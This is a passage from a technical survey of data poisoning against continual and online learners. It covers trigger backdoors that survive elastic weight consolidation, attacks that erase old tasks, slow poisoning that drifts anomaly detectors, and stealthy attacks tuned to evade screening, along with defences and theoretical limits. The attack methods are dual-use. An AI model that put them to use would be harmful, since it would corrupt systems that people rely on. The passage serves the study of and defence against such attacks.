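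The most damaging positions in the stream depended on the learning rate and on whether the attack was judged by its effect on the final model or on every model along the way. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model concentrated near the end of the stream, where little clean data followed to repair the damage. Attacks on every model tended to shift toward the beginning. When the rate fell quickly, the beginning was the most damaging place in both settings, because later examples hardly changed the weights. Fast-falling rates also made learners more vulnerable overall. An operator who slows learning down to limit future attackers may therefore give more power to an attacker who was present from the start.

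Guarding the labels would not have protected these classifiers, because reversing the sign of both the input and the label leaves their update unchanged. An attacker who can rewrite inputs can therefore reproduce the effect of any flipped label. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging recent models so that no small group of examples dominates, but they left testing this idea to others.

Both experiments used small, simple models, and both attackers knew the learner's update rule. Work on defences soon followed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack quickly brings the model within a chosen distance of the attacker's target, and strong if no number of altered examples can do so. An experiment can show that a defence is weak, but showing that it is strong requires a proof, called a certificate, because no experiment covers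 every attack.

### Permission to abstain

Another line of theory gives the learner a third answer. Besides "spam" and "not spam", the filter may say "unsure" and pass the message to a person. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a game with the following rounds:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input of their choice. If they do not, an honest input arrives from a fixed distribution.
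2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and either predicts a label or abstains.
3. The learner receives the true label.

The learner's error is the number of mistakes it makes on all inputs plus the number of times it abstains on honest ones. Abstaining on an injected input does not count as an error. The attacker may inject as many inputs as they like and may choose each one in response to everything that has happened so far, but they cannot remove honest inputs. Every label is correct.

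A simple spam filter shows why abstention helps. Suppose each message has a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and everything above some unknown cutoff is spam. The labels so far place the cutoff between the highest-scoring good message and the lowest-scoring spam. If the learner has to answer every time, the attacker can keep sending messages that score in this gap and force mistakes at a steady rate until the stream ends.

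A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake. It abstains wrongly only when an honest message lands there, and that message must be closer to the cutoff than every earlier honest message on its side. After n honest messages, the chance of this is roughly 2/n, and injected messages can only narrow the gap. Goel and colleagues show that the expected number of wrong abstentions over T rounds is at most 2 log T, or about 28 in a million rounds.

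A learner that predicts only when it is certain abstains too often when the set of possible rules is richer. If spam could also occupy a second range of scores that honest mail almost never enters, nearly any message might fall in that range, and the learner would abstain on almost everything. Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk a mistake when it would learn a lot from being wrong. For each input, the learner calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. It abstains if both labels would leave most of the uncertainty. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so that every mistake removes a large part of the uncertainty.

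Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability that the rules still consistent with the data could label k random honest inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension, d, is the largest k for which a set of rules can label some k inputs in every possible way. It is a standard measure of how flexible the set is, and equals 1 for cutoffs and 10 for linear classifiers with nine features. When the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, they bound the expected number of mistakes over T rounds by d² log T and the expected number of wrong abstentions by 6d. For d = 10 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 wrong abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects.

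In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both figures. Goel and colleagues' learner handles one value of k at a time and starts a new allowance of mistakes for each. The new learner combines them. If ρₖ is the probability for k inputs, it tracks

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d

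where β is a number the designer chooses. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ, never drops below 1, and falls by at least a quarter with every mistake. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed d log(1 + β) / log(4/3), while the expected number of wrong abstentions is at most 2T/β. With β = T, the same example gives about 480 mistakes and two wrong abstentions.

### How far the assumptions reach

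These bounds are strong because the assumptions remove much of what makes poisoning hard. Assuming that labels are true rules out attacks like that of the spammers who flagged their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail. Assuming a fixed honest distribution is an even bigger limitation for continual learning, since systems learn in use largely because the world changes. If a courier redesigns its delivery notices, the new messages are honest but do not come from the old distribution. The theory lets the filter abstain on them without penalty, as if an attacker had sent them, but the mail service would have to pay people to sort them. An attacker could also overwhelm those reviewers with doubtful messages without increasing the error that the theory counts.

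Blanchard and colleagues give an example that fits the assumptions better. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait. If the input is hostile, waiting only loses the speed gain, and the processor always learns the correct answer eventually. Blanchard and colleagues, along with others, have extended many of the bounds to systems that learn a label only when they make a prediction.

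Operators would also find it hard to confirm that a deployed learner meets its bound. A learner can never calculate its own abstention error, because nobody reveals which inputs the attacker injected, according to Heinzler's (2025) master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, which corrected inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs. The calculations inside the learner are another obstacle, because Goel and colleagues assume exact knowledge of certain probabilities. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) reports that estimating them naively would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

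### When the learner does not know what honest data look like

A deployed filter must learn what honest mail looks like from the mixed stream alone. Goel and colleagues could handle this case only for d = 1 and for rectangular rules, and the error grew roughly as √T instead of log T. Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that this faster growth is unavoidable, even for d = 1.

In the proof, the attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of input, and secretly makes one block the honest one. The learner sees the same stream whichever block that is. If it abstains, there is about a 1-in-√T chance that the input was honest and the abstention counts as an error. If it predicts, its chance of a mistake is similar, because what it learned in one block does not help in the next. Either way, the expected number of errors is about 1/√T per round and about √T over the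 whole stream, which is on the order of 1,000 errors in a million rounds.

Abstention still achieves something that is otherwise impossible. Blum and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can make a linear classifier with as few as two features err on a chosen input by adding many correctly labelled examples. With abstention, Edelman and Goel obtained a total error of about T^(2/3) for such classifiers. The attacker can still inject many inputs to spoil one prediction, but the learner can abstain on those inputs without penalty, so a single spoiled prediction adds little to the total.

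Yu and Blanchard then gave the first guarantee for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension, against an attacker who plans in advance. Blanchard and colleagues improved it to √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The table shows how the bounds grow. It omits constants, and it also omits logarithms where the distribution is unknown.

| Source | Honest distribution | Attacker | Mistakes | Wrong abstentions |
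|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Reacts | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Reacts | d log T | Constant |
| Goel and colleagues | Unknown, d = 1 only | Reacts | √T | √T |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Plans in advance | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Plans in advance | √(dT) | √(dT) |

An attacker who reacts to earlier inputs is harder to handle because the proofs depend on shuffling the honest inputs. If those inputs could have arrived in any order, the latest one is no more likely than the others to be among the few on which the learner would abstain. But when the attacker chooses injections in response to earlier honest inputs, a different order would have produced different injections, so this argument fails. Blanchard and colleagues come close to the √T rate against such attackers for linear classifiers and other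 sets of rules with enough structure. Their results leave open Yu and Blanchard's earlier question of whether any comparable bound holds for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension.

False labels are even harder to handle. Heinzler analysed labels with random noise, but only for cutoffs. In November 2026 Montasser let the attacker choose every label, and proved bounds against reacting attackers for linear classifiers and some neural networks. One setting of the method limits wrong abstentions and excess mistakes to about T^(2/3) each. But excess mistakes are those beyond what the best rule makes on the attacker's labels, so this is regret again. In the example with 600 flipped labels, a learner that always predicts 0 makes no excess mistakes and never abstains, so it fully meets this standard.

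## Attacks that make a system forget

Abstention protects a learner from kinds of input it has not yet learned to handle, but it does little when the learner loses the ability to handle a kind it had already learned. Some attackers want to cause that loss. A spammer with a stock of lottery scams, for example, would gain if the mail filter learned to catch fake invoices and forgot how to catch lottery scams. Engineers designed replay and the weight penalty to prevent accidental forgetting. Around 2020, researchers began testing both methods against attackers who cause forgetting on purpose.

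### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. While learning a new task, the model minimises

loss(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_new(θ) is the model's error on the new task's examples. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value when the model finished learning the old task, so the bracket measures how far the weight has moved since then. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to the old task, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

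Engineers estimate each weight's importance, Fᵢ, from the old task's data before they discard the data. For each example, they measure how steeply the error changes as the weight changes, square the result, and average the squares over all the examples. Suppose λ is 10 and two weights, with importances of 4 and 0.01, each move by 0.5. The first move adds 5 to the penalty and the second adds 0.0125, so training will mostly change the second weight to learn the new task.

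The formula does not account for whether the old knowledge was true. If a spammer has already planted a backdoor in the mail filter, such as one triggered by the odd footer phrase, the weights that produce it become part of θ*, and the engineers estimate importance partly from the spammer's messages. When the filter is later trained on delivery notices, the penalty can discourage changes to those weights. The strength of this effect is hard to predict, because once the filter classifies the spammer's messages with high confidence, small changes to the weights barely affect its error on them, so those messages contribute little to Fᵢ. Replay preserves the backdoor more directly, by training the filter on the spammer's messages again.

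### False memories

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) tested EWC on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A small neural network learned five tasks in a row. In one version, every task used the same ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. The attacker wanted to damage the network's performance on the first task without touching that task's training data. The attacker added a small grey square to 1% of the training images in each later task and labelled those images "0". This required seeing and changing the training data, but not access to the model's weights.

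The attack did not lower accuracy on ordinary first-task images, which was 98.0% with the attack and 97.8% without it. When half of the test images carried the grey square, accuracy fell to 68.6%, which implies that the model recognised only about 39% of the marked images. Poisoning only the last task had much less effect, and the model still recognised about 85% of the marked images. In another version, where each task was to tell two digits apart, poisoning one task was enough to lower accuracy on marked images to about 54%, little better than guessing.

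Umer and colleagues call this both targeted forgetting and false memory. "False memory" is the better name, because the model acquires a backdoor that also works on an old task but, by the usual measure, forgets nothing. Tests on clean examples would not reveal the backdoor. The US National Science Foundation funded the research.

A year later, Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, used a trigger that people cannot see, a faint frame around the digit made by raising black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five tasks used digits rotated by different angles, and the attacker again altered 1% of the training images in every task but the first. After training, they put the frame on every first-task test image except the zeros. EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 88.2% to 9.7%, and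 two related penalty methods did about as badly. Zeros make up about a tenth of the digits, so the trigger worked on almost every image that carried it.

The accuracy of generative replay, in which a second model (the generator) produces the old examples, fell from 95.5% to 11.6%, but this attack required more knowledge and data. The generator's clean, correctly labelled imitations of first-task images counteract the attacker's mislabelled ones. Umer and Polikar describe this as a natural defence against an attacker who does not know about it. Their attacker knew about it and also had first-task images. The attacker marked and mislabelled these images and inserted them into the later tasks, so the generator trained on them too.

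Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, exploited a different weakness of the generator, which poorly reproduces triggers that vary from image to image. Their attack increased forgetting while the learner's accuracy on its current task stayed high.

### Erasing a chosen task

A false memory causes harm only when the attacker can mark the inputs. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes an attack meant to make a model fail on ordinary, unmarked examples of an old task. A crude way to do this is to add mislabelled old examples to later training data. The PACOL attack seeks the same effect with correct labels. The attacker makes small changes to new-task images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in roughly the same direction as mislabelled old images would.

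The table gives accuracy on the first task for learners that used generative replay. The attacker knew the classifier's weights, had data from both the old task and the new ones, and poisoned the last two of five tasks. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Dataset | No attack | PACOL, 1% of data | PACOL, 5% of data | Wrong labels, 1% of data |
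|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3% | 87.3% | 83.4% | 49.6% |
| Split MNIST | 87.1% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 22.9% |
| Split SVHN | 71.0% | 68.8% | 59.8% | 35.5% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 76.9% |

PACOL lowered the learner's accuracy by 21 points on split MNIST at the larger budget but by fewer than three on CIFAR-10, where even wrong labels had little effect at a 1% budget. Liu and Ditzler tested EWC only on rotated digits, where its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 55.7% at a 5% budget. The drop at 1% was within the margin of error.

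An attacker without access to the weights could do nearly as well by training a substitute model. On split MNIST at 5%, an attacker who did not know the design of the victim's network reduced accuracy to 63.7%, about the same as a fully informed attacker did. But this attacker needed sample data from the old task to train the substitute.

Wrong labels do more damage than PACOL's images, but a filter can find them. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a set of images of zeros and ones, then tested several standard filters, which discarded the most suspicious 5% of the data. The simplest filter, which discards the images farthest from the average of their class, caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of PACOL's. Discarding images at random would have caught 5%. On CIFAR-10, a filter that examines the network's internal features instead of raw pixels caught 58% of PACOL's images. The US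 Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

### Erasing everything before the last task

In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) attacked all the earlier tasks at once. DARPA and the National Science Foundation helped fund the research. The acknowledgements in the published version list two DARPA contracts but don't name a programme.

The attacker has the model's weights and the data for its next task, but has no old data and does not know which method protects the old tasks. The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old data by searching for images that the model confidently assigns to each old class, then alters the new task's images so that training on them raises the error on the substitutes. The substitutes worked at least as well as real old data. In a test on EWC, the attack caused 28.8 points of forgetting with reconstructed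 images and 28.2 with real ones.

Abbasi and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker against five penalty methods. The "reckless" attacker tries only to make the system forget, while the "cautious" one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high in case the operator checks it. The figures below are for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that the researchers split into ten tasks of ten classes each. The attacker altered every image in the last task, changing each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. The forgetting columns show the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

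| Learner | Forgetting, clean data | Forgetting, random noise | Forgetting, cautious attack | Forgetting, reckless attack | New-task accuracy, clean → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 68.3% → 42.2% |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 65.6% → 49.0% |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 | 81.5% → 53.8% |
| MAS | 1.8 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 62.6% → 50.7% |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 70.1% → 47.0% |

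The random-noise column shows how much damage poor images do without any planning. Noise caused more forgetting in RWALK than the reckless attack did, but in EWC both attacks caused at least twice as much forgetting as noise. The cautious attack was not very well hidden. It lowered the learners' accuracy on the new task by 12 to 28 points, and an operator who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably have investigated. With a limit of 10% per pixel, the cautious attack on EWC was harder to notice because new-task accuracy fell by less than ten points, but forgetting rose only from 5.2 to 9.5 points.

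When Abbasi and colleagues increased λ to keep EWC's weights closer to their old values, the attack caused slightly less forgetting, but the learner's overall performance got much worse.

The team also attacked two learners that replayed real images from a buffer of 1,000. One of them forgot 18.9 points without an attack, 23.1 under attack, and 27.7 when the attacker could read the buffer. Its accuracy on the new task fell from 71% to about 50%. Replay therefore limited the extra forgetting but did not prevent the loss of accuracy on the new task.

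### Does the damage last?

In all four of these experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR images, the researchers poisoned the last task the model learned and tested the model immediately afterward. None of them trained it on more unpoisoned tasks to see whether the damage faded. Umer and colleagues write that the model will not forget the misinformation over time. The EWC formula gives a reason to expect this, but their experiment does not show it.

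Their figures give mixed indirect evidence. On the shuffled digits, a trigger that the attacker repeated over four tasks worked much better than one planted only in the last task, so the effect seems to accumulate. On the two-digit tasks, repetition made no difference. Most backdoors in federated learning fade once the attacker leaves, and research on language models has examined how backdoors survive later training. The missing experiment for penalty methods would take little work. Researchers would poison one task, train on several clean ones, and measure the trigger's effect after each.

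### Evasion attacks on continual learners

Some studies use similar vocabulary for a different problem. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) trained models on MNIST with EWC, several forms of replay and other methods, then applied three standard evasion attacks to the test images. They call the resulting mistakes false memories, but the attacks did not teach the models anything false, because they never changed the training data or the weights.

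Khan and colleagues also report that old tasks are easier to attack than recent ones. If so, forgetting may weaken a model's resistance to evasion before its ordinary accuracy drops. But their summary tables are hard to interpret. The captions describe the figures as losses of accuracy, yet one learner with 98.2% accuracy would then have lost 98.6 points. Another table lists 0.0% for a simple attack, which would mean no effect if the figure is a loss, or complete success if it is the remaining accuracy.

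The best-known evidence that consolidating old knowledge can make a network more robust also concerns evasion. Maxim Bazhenov's group at the University of California, San Diego, put trained networks through a phase modelled on sleep. During this phase, the network receives noisy input without labels, and a local rule strengthens connections between units that are active together and weakens others. In tests published in 2020, on handwritten digits and photographs of birds, networks were harder to fool with altered images after this phase and handled distorted ones better. The group later used a similar phase to reduce catastrophic forgetting.

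These results make it less likely that protecting old knowledge always weakens a network's security. They do not apply to poisoning, because the group did not corrupt the training data. A sleep phase reinforces patterns the network has already learned, so it might also reinforce an attacker's trigger if the network has learned one.

### Defences

Some defences let the model train on poisoned examples and try to limit the harm. *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer and Polikar, 2024) proposes one that tries to classify even the attacker's marked examples correctly. It works alongside any continual-learning method, and the defender does not need to know which task the attacker has chosen or what the trigger looks like. Because it does not have to find and remove poisoned examples first, it suits attacks that filters struggle to detect, such as faint triggers and PACOL's altered images.

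More recent papers differ in what data or knowledge the defender has. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) concerns learners that keep no old examples and so have no trusted data to compare with a suspicious task. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the defender knows which classes the current task may contain. The defender can therefore reject any example whose label belongs to another task, but not one with a wrong label from the current task.

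Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, look for poisoned tasks by measuring how much the model's weights change. An unusually large change may mean that the latest task has corrupted the model, or that a clean task is correcting damage from earlier attacks. Their score therefore combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the system restores the model it had before those two updates.

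The researchers split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks in each dataset. The score rose sharply at every attack, and the system detected all ten on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was close to that of an unattacked learner. Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect the attacks on CIFAR-100, because it stayed fairly stable during them.

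With every alarm, the system loses what it learned from two tasks, at least one of which may have been unpoisoned. An attacker who cannot corrupt the model might still slow its learning by setting off alarms. Hu and Duan accept that the method is useless when nearly every task is poisoned, since the system would then discard everything. They also prove that if the attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the tasks and shifts the data consistently, in some cases no penalty, however strong, guarantees that the model approaches the right answer, because the shift looks the same as a legitimate change in the data.

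The experiments also compared EWC with iCaRL, a method that replays stored examples. iCaRL did better when the attacker poisoned ten tasks in 100, because replaying clean examples repeatedly corrected the model. But it did significantly worse than the penalty methods when attacks were frequent and added targeted noise. An operator who expects occasional attacks therefore has some reason to prefer replay, as long as poisoned examples stay out of the buffer.

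### From small images to systems in use

These experiments show that methods for preventing forgetting do not by themselves protect a model from an attacker. They are weaker evidence of how much damage a real system would suffer. PACOL's effect nearly disappeared when the data changed from handwritten digits to small photographs. BrainWash still caused heavy forgetting on larger collections of photographs, but its attacker had the model's weights and altered every image in a task. A spammer attacking a mail service has neither advantage. These conditions are more realistic when a company downloads a model with public weights and trains it further on a dataset from an outside supplier.

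The tests also gave the learner separate tasks with known boundaries. Basic EWC needs such boundaries because engineers have to decide when to record θ* and estimate importance. A mail filter sees lottery scams, invoices and delivery notices mixed together in changing proportions, so its engineers would have to choose those times themselves. An attacker who could guess the times might send poisoned data just before them.

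Many current systems start from a large pretrained model, which may help the defender. In Hu and Duan's experiments, the CIFAR-100 learner trained only a final layer on top of a pretrained model, and its accuracy was steadier under attack than that of the CIFAR-10 learner, which started from scratch. The two learners also differed in dataset and design, so the comparison is only suggestive. Freezing most of the weights also limits what a model can learn, so it gains some of its steadiness by adapting less.

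The false-memory attacks probably carry over best to spam filters. An odd phrase in an email footer works much like a grey square in the corner of an image, and someone with many mail accounts can supply both the phrase and the false labels. PACOL and BrainWash are harder to adapt because they make small changes to pixel values, and a spammer cannot change a word by 6%.

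## Slow poisoning, and telling it from ordinary change

BrainWash does all its damage in one training task, but an attacker who can wait can spread the damage over many small steps. How far this slow poisoning moves a model depends on how quickly the model discards old data and how much unpoisoned data it receives in the meantime. Both effects appear even in a detector that stores only an average.

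### Moving an average

Suppose an anomaly detector in an industrial plant stores 100 past readings, each a list of temperatures, pressures and flows. It calculates their mean and accepts any new reading within a distance r of that mean. A reading farther away raises an alarm, and the detector does not learn from it.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a dangerous reading that lies 4r from the mean. Sending it now would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends readings at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the dangerous one. The detector accepts each of them and its mean moves slightly, so the attacker can place the next one a little farther out. Once the mean has moved by 3r, the dangerous reading is close enough to be accepted.

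The number of readings this takes depends on what happens to the old data. If the detector keeps everything, the first attack reading is one of 101 and moves the mean by r/101, the second moves it by r/102, and each later one moves it less. After i attack readings, the mean has moved by at most r × ln(1 + i/100). Setting this equal to 3r gives i = 100(e³ − 1), or about 1,900 readings.

If each new reading instead replaces a random old one, the mean moves by about r/100 every time, because the discarded reading lies, on average, at the current mean and the new one lies r beyond it. Since the steps do not shrink, the attacker needs only about 300 readings.

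Kloft and Laskov proved both formulas in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). Nelson and Joseph had reached the first by a different method in 2006. Kloft and Laskov also showed that an attacker's best strategy is to aim at the edge in a straight line. German and European public funds supported their work.

Kloft and Laskov also examined a detector that discards the old reading most similar to the new one, which should keep the stored data varied and make the mean harder to move. In simulations, the mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack readings. When each reading contained many measurements, the mean moved faster than under random replacement.

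Keeping all the data is the safest of these rules, but it also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. If a new pump permanently changes the plant's normal readings by a small amount, a detector that keeps everything needs 900 new readings to adjust to 90% of the change. With random replacement, it needs about 230. The gap widens as the detector ages, because each new reading makes up a smaller share of the growing archive.

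### When honest readings keep arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new reading. Suppose now that the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, and that each new reading takes the place of a random old one. An attack reading pushes the mean outward by r/100. An honest reading pulls it back, on average, by a hundredth of the distance D that it has already moved. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the mean settles near

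D = νr / (1 − ν)

With a 10% share, the attacker can hold the mean about 0.11r from its starting point. The mean gets 95% of the way there after about 330 readings, and the attacker gains almost nothing by continuing for another year.

| Distance the mean must move | Attack readings needed if all data are kept | Attack readings needed with random replacement | Share needed if honest readings keep arriving |
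|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 20 | 18 | 15% |
| r | 172 | 100 | 50% |
| 2r | 639 | 200 | 67% |
| 3r | 1,909 | 300 | 75% |

The second and third columns apply when the attacker sends everything, and the last applies when replacement is random. For short distances, keeping all the data gives almost no extra protection.

The formula for D also assumes that the detector accepts every honest reading. But as the mean moves, the detector starts to reject honest readings on the side the mean is moving away from, which then no longer pull it back. Suppose the honest readings are single numbers spread evenly between −r and +r. An attacker with a 10% share can then hold the mean at about 0.25r instead of 0.11r, while the detector rejects nearly 13% of honest readings. If the attacker's share exceeds 20%, the remaining honest readings can no longer balance the attack, and the attacker can move the mean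 any distance.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate, the share of honest readings that the detector rejects. If it rises above a limit α, the operator stops the learning and restores an earlier, safe state. The mean then moves, on average, by no more than

r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 10% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.117r, slightly more than the 0.11r given by the simpler formula. Kloft and Laskov suggest estimating the false-alarm rate by holding new data back for a period, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from them.

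The proof assumes that untampered readings always centre on the same point. When a new pump shifts that point, the false-alarm rate rises without any attack, and the rule halts the learning just when the plant needs it to adjust to the new readings.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and on attacks from 20 classes of exploit. The exploits lay slightly outside the accepted region, by 0.06 to 0.18 times r, so an attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

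A share of that size would be hard to produce on a busy public website, as Kloft and Laskov point out, but easy on a quiet one. It may take an attacker no extra effort in a plant where one compromised controller supplies a fifth of the readings.

### Poisoning a network monitor over several weeks

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied slow poisoning of a more elaborate detector, which monitored traffic on Abilene, a research network spanning the United States. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. It treated variation along the four strongest patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much variation remained outside them. Its operators would retrain it every week, after removing anything it had flagged.

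The attacker in the study plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. Beforehand, they send junk traffic along the same route, adding most when the route is already busy, so that its traffic varies more. At the next retraining, the detector learns this variation as one of the network's main patterns, so the later flood looks normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After a week of junk that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%, even though the attacker could see only the traffic at their own point of entry. With the same amount of junk, an attacker who could see and predict traffic on every link raised the figure to 38%, though Rubinstein and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic. When junk raised average traffic by 20%, the detector did little better than random guessing. *Evading Anomaly Detection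 through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reports that using more than four patterns did not help.

In the slow version, the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage each week. With growth of 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks, and with growth of 15% it missed more than 70%. The detector could reject junk traffic before each retraining, but at the slower growth rates it rejected only about 5% of it. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after a month enough had got through to corrupt the detector, and the rejection rate fell to the same low level.

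The attacker needed about 18% extra traffic to reach the 50% mark in a single week. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the slow attacker's final volume was only slightly lower. The advantage of going slowly was avoiding a large jump in any single week.

The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic that did not drift from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the detector did not work reliably from one week to the next even without an attacker. They considered the simulation an easy case in which the detector should have succeeded. They also observed that in changing conditions a learner cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning.

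Their defence replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. A few extreme values can greatly increase a variance but hardly affect a median, so junk traffic has less effect on the detector's model of normal traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and that it performed about as well as the old one when there was no attack. Medians give less protection against an attacker who supplies most of the data on a route, because the attacker then controls the middle values too.

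Other detectors may be harder to corrupt. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal inputs and flags those it reproduces badly. On data from an industrial control system, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the poisoning of industrial detectors much less than evasion, so it is hard to know how widely this result holds.

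### How well any detector can do

Rubinstein and colleagues' remark about drift has an exact form. Imagine that the mail service knew how likely every possible week of reports was in ordinary conditions (a distribution P) and under attack (a distribution Q). Any detector that looks only at the reports amounts to a set A of weeks on which it raises the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the chance that an ordinary week falls in the set. Its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), the chance that a week under attack does not. Therefore

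false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose reports of bogus delivery notices rise slightly in 60% of ordinary weeks, moderately in 30% and sharply in 10%. In weeks under attack, the figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.3, so the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 0.7. An alarm that goes off only for sharp rises reaches this limit, with 10% false alarms and 60% misses. If it also goes off for moderate rises, misses fall to 30% but false alarms increase to 40%.

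If the attacker matches the ordinary pattern exactly, the distance is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 1. A detector that sounds a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks can then catch at most 5% of attacks, which is no better than sounding the alarm at random. More computing power or a larger neural network would not change this, because the inequality holds for every possible set A.

An attack made in small steps can still be detected. Suppose an attacker shifts the average of a sensor's readings by a tenth of their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If the readings are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution, the total variation distance between the original and shifted data, which runs from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (fully distinguishable), is 0.04 for one reading, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000. A defender who kept comparing readings with a fixed, clean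 baseline would eventually notice the shift.

With natural drift, the defender has no fixed baseline. If ageing sensors often shift by a tenth of a standard deviation without an attack, P has to include every way untampered readings might change over a year. An attacker who chooses each of those changes as often as it occurs naturally can make P and Q identical, however long the defender watches.

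Such an attacker can only change the data in ways that might also occur naturally. This rules out some attacks but still allows serious ones, such as the flood of imitation courier notices that trains the mail filter to block real notices. Proofs that bound the total damage do not require anyone to detect the attack.

### Attacks built to avoid detection

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on what attackers gain and lose by hiding. The targets are simulated robots that learn to predict the result of each action. The defender screens new training data with a running total of prediction errors, a standard way to find small, persistent changes. The table shows how well this screening worked on a pushing task and a walking task. The score is the chance that a poisoned recording looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

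| Attack | Score | Clean data flagged | Poisoned data flagged | False alarms + misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, pushing | 0.864 | 6% | 40% | 0.66 |
| Stealthy, pushing | 0.509 | 6% | 8% | 0.98 |
| Stealthy, walking | 0.520 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

This detector performed close to chance against the stealthy attacks. Another detector might have done better, since testing one method cannot show that the two kinds of data were indistinguishable.

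*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict quantities, reports that avoiding detection makes each poisoned example less effective. An attacker can still achieve the same goals by using more examples. This makes a cap on each source's contribution more valuable, because stealthy attackers need the most poisoned examples.

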